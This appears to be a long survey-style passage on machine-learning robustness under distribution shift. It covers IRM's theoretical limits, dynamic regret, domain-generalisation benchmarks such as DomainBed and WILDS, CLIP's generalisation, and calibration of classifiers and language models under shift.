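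Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested this hope mathematically. In their model, each input is a mixture of invariant features, whose relationship to the label is fixed, and d_e environmental features, whose averages for each label vary between domains. They gave the learner infinitely many examples from each domain, so any failure would come from the objective rather than a shortage of data. When the mixture is linear, and apart from some degenerate cases, IRM finds the ideal invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d_e training domains, so a problem with 100 environmental features needs at least 101. For complex data such as images, they expect environmental features to far outnumber the available domains.

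Two environmental features are enough to show what goes wrong. Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the features have independent noise of variance 1 and the following averages:

| Domain | First feature | Second feature | First + 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 3y | 1y | 5y |
| Training domain 2 | 1y | 2y | 5y |
| New domain | −2y | −1y | −4y |

Neither feature has the same relationship to the label in both training domains, but the combination in the last column does. The best classifier on that combination is the same in both domains, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. It is right about 99% of the time in those domains but wrong about 96% of the time in the new one. Training on the third domain as well would have ruled it out, because no combination of two features can keep the same relationship to the label across three domains like these. In general,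 each training domain adds one equation and each environmental feature adds one unknown, so a misleading combination exists whenever there are at least as many environmental features as domains. Using that combination also gives a lower training risk than the ideal predictor, so IRM selects it instead.

If the mixture isn't linear, adding domains no longer helps in this way. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. It differs from the ideal predictor on a fraction of the training data that shrinks exponentially with d_e, the number of environmental features. With 1,000 such features, this fraction is below one in 10^54 by one version of their formula, so no realistic dataset could reveal the difference. In practice IRM replaces its constraint with a penalty, which is close to zero for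 this predictor. In a domain far enough from the training ones, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every input, and if the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on roughly 97% of inputs or more.

The proof removes IRM's guarantee by showing that a bad solution exists, although training might still find a better one. It does not determine how IRM scores on benchmarks. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the proof to several successors of IRM, including one that penalises differences in risk between domains. They add that if the training domains covered the whole range of possible environments, ERM or DRO could be expected to do just as well as IRM.

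IRM also needs someone to divide the data into domains, which is awkward when conditions change continuously. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) drops this requirement and uses only the order in which the data arrived. The method trains a network to produce features that are useful for the main task but that a shift detector cannot distinguish from independent and identically distributed data. In the leading example, a simulated robot learns from demonstrations in which the colours of the table and the bowl change slightly after each third of the sequence. The detector could pick up this change if the features encoded colour, so the network must learn features that ignore it, and the robot then copes with tables of very different colours.

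The detector works like a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the data are identically distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 100 times the initial stake is at most 1%. This guarantee limits false alarms, but not the robot's errors in a new room. The method relies on the training sequence containing mild forms of the shifts that will occur in use, where Majumdar expects them to be exaggerated or reversed. If the colours never varied in training, the detector would have no shift to detect, and the features could still depend on colour.

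### When detecting the unfamiliar is possible

Even if theory can't guarantee that a model will be right on new inputs, it might guarantee that the model will recognise them as new. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, by Fang and colleagues (2022), addresses this question using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, comes close to the best possible performance with high probability. The later *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives conditions for learnability under two measures of performance, risk and AUC. Risk is the expected loss, and AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. The results imply that there may be no algorithm that works in all scenarios, although detection is learnable in some.

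Detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult because the training data come only from the familiar distribution, while unfamiliar inputs could be anything. If some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones, no detector can separate the two. Even if the two never overlap, a detector trained on pictures of cats must accept some pictures it has not seen before, or it would reject every new picture of a cat, and it may also accept pictures of foxes.

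*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that earlier theory was too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the size needed may depend on the problem. In several cases, a negative result becomes positive under non-uniform learnability, and the paper gives an algorithm for each case where detection is learnable.

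A simple example shows what the weaker, non-uniform guarantee provides. Suppose familiar inputs lie in some region, unfamiliar ones lie at least a distance γ outside it, and the detector accepts whatever is within a distance r of a training example. If r shrinks slowly as the data accumulate, the detector will eventually succeed for any given γ. But no sample size is enough for every γ, since the gap could always be narrower. An engineer who doesn't know γ therefore can't tell whether the detector has seen enough data to work. For a deployed system, this is much less reassuring than a uniform guarantee.

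### The price of continual change

Everything so far concerns one shift, from the training distribution to another. For a sequence of distributions, theorists use dynamic regret. At each step t a learner picks x_t, which one can think of as the current settings of a model, and suffers a loss ℓ_t(x_t). Its dynamic regret after T steps is

Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ min_x ℓ_t(x)

which is its total loss minus that of a rival who knows the best choice at every moment. Much of the theory of online learning uses an easier rival, who must make one fixed choice throughout. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, show how much easier with a simple example. Let the loss be x² for the first half of the period and x² − 2x for the second. The best choice is 0 at first and 1 later, while the best fixed choice is ½, which loses an extra 0.25 at every step. A learner could match the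 fixed rival perfectly and still never be close to right.

Besbes and colleagues limit how much the world may change in total:

V = Σ sup_x |ℓ_t(x) − ℓ_{t−1}(x)|

This has the same form as Jin and Lee's limit on the volatility of a sequence of environments. The change may be a steady drift or a few large jumps. The learner receives noisy gradients, meaning imperfect information about which direction would have lowered its loss. The losses are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

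Their strategy is simple to the point of rudeness. Take an algorithm designed to compete with the fixed rival, run it for Δ steps, throw away what it has learned, and start again. The total regret is then at most about

(T/Δ) × √Δ + 2ΔV

The first term is the cost of relearning T/Δ times, at about √Δ each time. The second is the cost of relying on old information within each run. A long Δ reduces the first and increases the second. They balance when Δ is about (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret then grows as

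V^(1/3) T^(2/3)

Besbes and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no strategy can do better by more than a constant factor. The numbers for a million steps, ignoring constants, are as follows.

| Total change V | Best interval between restarts | Total regret | Average regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No restarts | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 steps | 100,000 | 0.1 |
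| 1,000,000 | 1 step | 1,000,000 | 1 |

If losses range from 0 to 1, the last row describes a world that can change completely at every step. The learner's best plan is then to discard all past data immediately, and its average regret is as large as the scale allows. The second column shows that the useful length of memory shrinks as change speeds up and doesn't depend on how much data the system could store.

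The average regret per step is (V/T)^(1/3), where V/T is the rate of change, so halving the average would require the world to change eight times more slowly. If V stays at 1,000 while the run becomes ten times longer, the average falls from 0.1 to about 0.046. If V grows in proportion to T, as one would expect in open-ended deployment, the average stays constant. Besbes and colleagues prove that in this case the total regret of any strategy grows at least in proportion to T. More experience doesn't close the gap, because old data goes out of date as fast as new data arrives.

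When a distribution keeps changing at a steady rate, theory can't guarantee that a learner will catch up, but its regret may still be tolerable. A change of one millionth per step, continued forever, gives an average regret of about 0.01, which many engineers would accept. Besbes and colleagues note that the literature on Kalman filters, a standard tool for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, typically deals with total change that grows in proportion to time. Someone tracking an aircraft only expects the lag to stay small. If the steady change is large, however, theory can't guarantee anything useful.

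Later work has refined V, which counts the largest change in the loss anywhere, even at settings no sensible learner would choose. Chen, Wang and Wang (2017), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under Lp,q-Variation Measures*, use measures that give less weight to changes confined to short periods or to small parts of the range of choices. They obtain matching upper and lower bounds on regret for smooth and strongly convex losses, but find that regret can grow much larger as the number of dimensions increases. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) studies a d-dimensional problem in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it picked. The regret there is at least of the order of d^(2/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3), so going from 1 dimension to 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by 100.

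The proof of that lower bound divides time into blocks and starts a new problem in each, so that nothing learned in one block helps in the next. The limit on V restricts how often the problem can change, and the proof makes the blocks as short as that limit permits.

These theorems rely on conditions that most deployed systems do not meet. They assume feedback at every step, whereas test-time adaptation learns only from the model's own predictions. They also assume convex losses, which deep networks do not have. Choosing the best Δ requires knowing V, at least roughly, before the changes happen.

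### Assumptions that expire

Operators can check some of the conditions behind these guarantees while a system runs. They can estimate how far incoming data diverge from the training data without any labels. If they keep collecting feedback, they can also estimate recent values of V and shorten the system's memory when change speeds up. Checking λ requires labels from the target. Operators may learn only from a failure whether the set U in DRO was wide enough, or whether the training domains outnumbered the environmental features. All of these checks use data that have already arrived, so extending the guarantee to next year's data requires assuming that next year's change will be of the same kind.

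Theory supports Jin and Lee's objection to treating robustness as something to settle before deployment. A guarantee made in advance covers only the changes its assumption admits, and nobody can list in advance all the changes that an open-ended deployment will face. Continual adaptation still needs an assumption, but about how fast the distribution will change rather than what it will be, and it also needs ongoing feedback. Where change is both fast and unending, the lower bounds hold for every possible learner, so no amount of work on adaptation will close that part of the gap.

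## Benchmark tests of domain generalisation

Theory gives few guarantees that a model will work in an unseen domain, but a method without a guarantee might still cope with the shifts that occur in practice. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are collections of datasets with shared rules for training and scoring. In careful comparisons, methods designed for domain generalisation have rarely done much better than ERM. Pretraining on more data has brought large gains, but these are harder to interpret.

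### How the methods work

IRM and GroupDRO change what the training procedure optimises. Several other methods try to make a network's features look alike in every training domain. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is one of the simplest. A network turns each picture into d numbers, its features, and CORAL compares how these numbers vary together in two domains. If C_S and C_T are the two covariance matrices, the CORAL loss, as *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) defines it, is

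ℓ_CORAL = (1 / 4d²) ‖C_S − C_T‖²

where the double bars tell us to square every entry of the difference and add up the results. Take two features that each have variance 1 and have covariance 0.5 in one domain, while in the other domain their variances are 2 and 1 and their covariance is 0. The entries differ by 1, 0, and twice by 0.5. The squares add up to 1.5, and dividing by 16 gives a loss of about 0.09.

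Training then minimises the classification loss plus λ times this penalty, as *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) sets out. Setting λ to 0 gives ERM. If λ is very large, the network could minimise the penalty by giving every picture the same features, which would be useless for classification, so someone has to choose a value in between.

*Deep CORAL* (2016) introduced this loss for domain adaptation, where the second domain is the unlabelled target. Domain generalisation has no target data, so the penalty compares the training domains with each other, usually on both means and covariances. It ignores any other differences between the feature distributions, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. For example, a feature that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half has the same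 mean and variance as one with a standard normal distribution, so CORAL would treat the two as aligned.

Adversarial alignment is more thorough. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second network to predict from the main network's features which domain a picture came from, and trains the main network to produce features that make this prediction fail. Ben-David and colleagues estimated the divergence between two domains in a similar way, but DANN also trains the features to reduce that estimate. The C-DANN variant matches the domains separately for each label. This stops the dogs of one training domain from lining up with the cats of another, but it can't do the same for the unseen domain, because no labels are available there.

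Other methods alter the training examples. Mixup blends pairs of examples from different domains. For instance, it might combine 70% of a photographed dog with 30% of a sketched cat and label the result "70% dog, 30% cat". Augmentation crops, flips or recolours pictures at random. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as removing features, because a network that sees the same dog in many colours learns to ignore colour. This helps if colour is what changes between domains, but the paper acknowledges that choosing the right augmentation takes some luck.

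Weight averaging takes the average of many successive versions of a network's weights during training, without changing the data or the loss function. The average may lie in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms. SWAD averages the weights over a stretch of one training run, chosen to avoid overfitting. Ensemble of Averages combines the predictions of averaged models from several runs.

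One can also take a network pretrained on a much larger dataset and fine-tune it on the task at hand. Nearly all recent work on images does this, whatever other methods it adds.

### Leaving one domain out

PACS, a typical dataset, contains 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three styles, test it on the fourth, repeat this for each style and average the four scores. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, ERM scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons, an average of 85.7%.

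Hyperparameters, which are settings such as λ and the learning rate, are difficult to choose. In ordinary machine learning, researchers try several values and keep whichever does best on validation data from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalisation no such data are available, because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. In many earlier papers, researchers didn't explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters, so a reported improvement could have come from tuning on the test domain.

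Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules in DomainBed, their software for running such tests. The first keeps the settings that do best on spare data pooled from the training domains. The second holds out each training domain in turn and keeps the settings that do best on average on the held-out ones. The third, the "oracle", uses validation data from the test domain itself. They don't consider the oracle a valid way of testing, but it indicates how much better selection might help. The table gives average accuracy across seven datasets for seven of their nine methods. (MMD is another alignment method, which uses a different measure of distance from CORAL's.)

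| Method | Pooled training domains | Held-out training domains | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

Changing the rule shifts ERM's score by about five points, but no method beats ERM by a full point under any rule. A paper that tuned its own method with the oracle and its ERM baseline without it could therefore report a large gain even if the method were no better than ERM.

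IRM scores below ERM under the first two rules and above it under the third, the oracle. Its lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits that IRM's inventors constructed, in which the relationship between image and label differs between domains. With the oracle, IRM gets 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM gets 58.5%, but IRM averages about 1.8 points less than ERM on the other six datasets. On Colored MNIST, both get about 52% when the settings are chosen on the pooled training domains, and only about 35% when they are chosen on held-out training domains. Some settings apparently allow IRM to find the invariant solution, but they could not be identified from the training domains.

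### DomainBed and WILDS

These comparisons required training 45,900 networks. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the study three times with fresh random choices. Their ERM beat the best previously published results on all four datasets they compared. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspected that a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and noted that the same changes might improve rival methods.

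A method can match ERM on some of these datasets without being very accurate. ERM gets only 47.2% on Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife camera photographs from different places, and 41.2% on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in several visual styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wondered whether ERM was as good as possible or just as bad as the other methods. They also asked why anyone should expect a network trained on realistic pictures to recognise cartoons.

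In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of testing to shifts that arise in practice. They prepared ten datasets with specialists in each field, and tuned every method on a validation domain that was in neither the training set nor the test set. The table below shows five of the ten datasets. The measures differ between rows, but higher is always better, and the last four columns are all out-of-distribution scores.

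| Task | What is new in the test | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Toxic online comments | Score is for the worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Years; score is for the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
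| Code completion | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Scores on the tumour data vary by six to eight points between repeats of the same method, so that row is weak evidence that any method is better than another. The specialised methods clearly succeed only on the comments data. There, every demographic group in the test also appears in the training data, which is the situation GroupDRO's guarantee covers. Even so, GroupDRO's worst-group score of 70.0% is far below ERM's average of 92.2% over all comments.

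A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the shift caused it, because the new domain may simply be harder. Wheat, for instance, grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual heads harder to pick out. To test for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model for several datasets, partly on data from the test domain. On the wheat images that model scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for one trained only on other regions, so the difficulty of the images doesn't fully explain the lower score.

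We can't use the WILDS results to estimate how often distribution shifts harm performance, because Koh and colleagues chose only datasets with a large performance drop. They left out others on which standard models held up reasonably well, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places.

### The verdict on ERM in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers repeat that ERM is hard to beat, but not all of them offer new evidence. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that no algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM, but it cites earlier work for this, as does *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* does provide new evidence, comparing training objectives on phone sensor data rather than images. In one of its two settings, no objective significantly beat ERM and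 several did significantly worse. In the other, none differed significantly from ERM. The best alternative, an improved recipe called ERM++, gained 0.8 points on average, which was within the noise, but about two points with two of the network designs.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that its method, domain-informed ERM, beat ERM on the pooled data in most configurations on PACS. The method adds information about the domain to the model's input, in this case a short text such as "a pencil sketch". This requires knowing what kind of domain a picture comes from, which plain ERM does not. The gains were marginal with the largest pretrained models. One configuration reached 98.6%, so PACS leaves little room for any method to score much higher than the others.

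Yu and colleagues tested ten methods for predicting how well an existing model will do on new, unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. The predictions were good for synthetic corruptions, such as artificial noise, but generally failed for natural shifts. Earlier researchers had mostly tested such methods on corruptions and so had overestimated them. Operators who can't be sure that a model generalises could use these predictions to detect when it stops doing so, but on this evidence the predictions are least reliable for the kinds of shift that occur in practice.

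Research on hyperparameter selection also continues. Liu and colleagues studied how to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of a model, to deploy from a single training run. They proved that no rule using only the training domains can always pick the most accurate checkpoint. If two checkpoints give different answers for an input, one possible target domain contains only that input, labelled with the first checkpoint's answer, and another contains only that input, labelled with the second's. The training data are the same in both cases, so the rule must sometimes choose wrongly.

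They propose keeping every checkpoint whose accuracy on the training domains is within half a percentage point of the best, then choosing the one with the lowest calibration error on those domains. Over 360 runs on two datasets, this improved calibration on the unseen domain. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to +0.50, so there may have been no gain. Across 540 runs, including those on the dataset used to develop the rule, accuracy fell by at least one point in 14%. The accuracy filter is essential because choosing by calibration error alone picked the untrained network in about 95% of runs on a dataset with 65 classes. An untrained network guesses blindly with about 2% confidence, which is close to how often it is right, so its calibration error is low.

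### Accuracy on the line

Specialised methods add little accuracy on a new domain, but whatever improves accuracy on the old domain often improves it on the new one too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy. After they rescaled both axes, the points often lay almost on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and tested on a careful reconstruction of its test set, the fit had an R² of 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect line. For the satellite images from WILDS, it was 0.984. Changing the network's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

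The rescaling uses Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple model where two classes form round clouds of points. The shift moves the centres of the clouds and changes their spread, and for a linear classifier in many dimensions

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before it)

where α is the factor by which the distance between the centres changes and γ is the factor for the spread. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 98% falls to about 92%. The better model stays ahead and also loses less.

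The derivation assumes that the shift moves the centres in a direction unrelated to the model. An adversary who knows the model could choose the worst direction, and the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy would fail. It also fails without an adversary. On the tumour slides, models with the same 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, but noise with the same covariance as the images raised it to 0.93, as the derivation predicts.

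Pretraining had mixed effects. Fine-tuned models were more accurate both before and after the shift. On the satellite images they stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, while on the wildlife photographs they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining pictures helped with new camera positions because they show things from many viewpoints, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above. They also describe concurrent research in which pretrained models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness, meaning their height above the line. Fine-tuning therefore needs some care, because the extra training that helps most on the old domain can remove some of the benefit of pretraining.

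The line is a good guide for choosing among models, but drawing it requires labelled data from the new domain. Its slope differs between shifts, so the slope for one new hospital can't be assumed to hold for the next.

### Whether scale has solved the problem

It is unclear whether models trained on data from across the web cope with new domains better than the small models these benchmarks tested. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* credits web-trained models with significant progress. But several of its tests involve training on scenes from a computer game and testing on real streets, and a model already trained on web photographs has probably seen plenty of real streets.

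The main test case has been CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. CLIP does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings designed as an unfamiliar domain for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection mostly of photographs. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether this was because CLIP had seen similar drawings in training. They took about 200 million captioned images from the web, added ImageNet, and removed the 8.3 million images that resembled a test drawing more closely than anything in ImageNet did. A CLIP model trained on the rest got 44.8% on the drawings, compared with 50.2% before the removal. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy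 on photographs, would be expected to get about 14%, so near-copies of the test images were evidently not the main explanation for CLIP's performance.

To test the model on a drawing of a dog, however, the procedure removed similar drawings of dogs from the training data but left drawings of cats, chairs and everything else. A year later, most of the same researchers found that at least 6.4% of the supposedly cleaned images were still renditions, their term for drawings, paintings, clip art and the like (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, and assembled 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They also removed misfiled pictures from the test sets.

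| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation. CLIP lost about the same proportion of its accuracy with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so they expect the loss to persist at larger scales. That is an extrapolation, because CLIP's original training set was seven times larger than their largest, and nobody had run a comparable experiment at that size.

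"Illusion" seems a little strong. A score of 17.8% on tests with hundreds of classes is well above chance, so something does transfer. In a further experiment, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so scale makes a new domain easier to learn, even though the model still needs examples of it. Somebody who wants to classify drawings today has no reason to care whether CLIP generalises to them or has seen them before, but the difference matters for domains that did not exist when the training data were collected.

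### One new domain at a time

Leaving out one domain is a sound way to measure transfer to a fixed, unseen domain. A hospital deciding whether to install a model trained elsewhere faces roughly this problem. For such a hospital, the results support starting with a good pretrained model, tuning ERM carefully and distrusting small reported gains.

PACS tests each model on only one shift. Its four scores come from separately trained models, each tested on one new style, so the order of the styles makes no difference. The models also never change after training. The scores therefore can't show how a model would perform on a second or third shift after deployment, or whether updating it after the first would help or harm its later performance.

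The second selection rule in DomainBed, which holds out each training domain in turn, also assumes that the training and test domains all come from one stable population of domains. This is plausible for another hospital in the same country this year, but less so for the same hospital in twenty years. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered all such assumptions untestable in advance, and they saw promise in algorithms that adapt during use. They also advised anyone who needed to classify cartoons in practice to collect and label a few.

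## Tests of uncertainty estimation and of detecting unfamiliar inputs

No training method makes a model accurate in every new domain, but a model that reliably flagged its likely mistakes would still be useful. An operator could act on the confident answers and send the rest to a person. However, most warning signals become less reliable as the data move away from the training distribution, which is when the operator needs them most. Adaptive conformal inference has a guarantee that holds however the data change, but it only covers how often the method's prediction sets contain the true answer on average over the long run.

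### Confidence and temperature

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a score z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. If a picture gets logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for rabbit, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the network answers "dog" with about 87% confidence. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so even for a picture of a fox, the probabilities of dog, cat and rabbit total 100%.

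A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 87% confidence are right 87% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the only other bin holds 400 with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%.

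In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that large networks were usually overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its loss further only by raising its confidence. To correct this, they recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the probabilities in the example become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

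The engineer chooses T using labelled data that the network did not train on, and Guo and colleagues assume that these data come from the same distribution as the test data. If the distribution shifts, T may no longer be right. A network can also have a low ECE without its confidence being informative, as the untrained network in the checkpoint study did.

### Ensembles and disagreement

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed estimating uncertainty with a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities.

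An ensemble also lets one split uncertainty into two parts. For a question with two possible answers, the entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

measured in nats. It is 0 for a certain answer and about 0.69 for an even split. The decomposition is then

H(average prediction) = average of the members' entropies + disagreement

The first term on the right, aleatoric uncertainty, is noise that more data would not remove, such as the ambiguity of a blurred photograph. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about which model is correct. The table shows the calculation for an ensemble of two networks, each giving its probability that a picture shows a dog rather than a cat.

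| Members' predictions | Total uncertainty | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first row, the two networks assign fairly high probabilities to different classes. In the second, both assign similar probabilities to cat and dog. The third row is appropriate for a clear picture of a dog. But if the picture shows an aeroplane, the same numbers are dangerous, because both parts of the uncertainty are low even though the prediction is wrong. Both networks were trained on the same cats and dogs, so they may have learned the same features and made the same mistake.

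More training data can make model uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that unlimited familiar data would remove doubt about the right model, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks whose last layer had a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. As the training set grew, that distribution narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

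### Calibration as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under shift. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also used records of clicks on online advertisements, and replaced a growing share of the categories in these with random ones, as a rough imitation of categories that appear and disappear over time. The table gives the ECE for the median shifted dataset and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the datasets exceeded. (Dropout here means averaging the predictions of one network while switching off random parts of it.)

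| Data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

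On images, temperature scaling still helped, but much less under strong distortion than under mild. Ensembles were the most robust, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong shift, so the extra size of an ensemble doesn't explain its advantage. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ensembles didn't improve calibration, though they ranked the advertisements more accurately at most levels of shift.

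Inputs from entirely new classes were even harder to handle. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

Artificial distortions are a poor guide to natural shifts, as domain generalisation benchmarks also showed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners and new ways of staining tissue. Ensembles again improved calibration. Starting from a foundation model also helped, because of its pretraining rather than its size, and ensembles of models built this way gave the best results.

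Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single models under shift by adding pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used for recalibration. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift. In ensembles, however, the same pictures often made calibration worse. Methods that improved calibration under shift also often worsened it on familiar data, so an operator has to decide which matters more before knowing how much the data will shift.

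### Confidence in language models

Language models have similar problems. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which summarises earlier research, larger models tend to be better calibrated before training on human feedback, but that training harms calibration at every size. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested language models that had undergone a related kind of preference training. Under distribution shift, they were clearly overconfident at medium and high confidence, and temperature scaling only partly corrected this.

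Good calibration on familiar questions is also weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence estimates on one group of languages and tested them on another, then did the same across different sets of maths problems and general questions. Its preferred method had a calibration error of 0.08 when the languages changed, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities that the models assign to their own words. Another method was well calibrated in-distribution but did worse than those raw probabilities when the maths problems changed.

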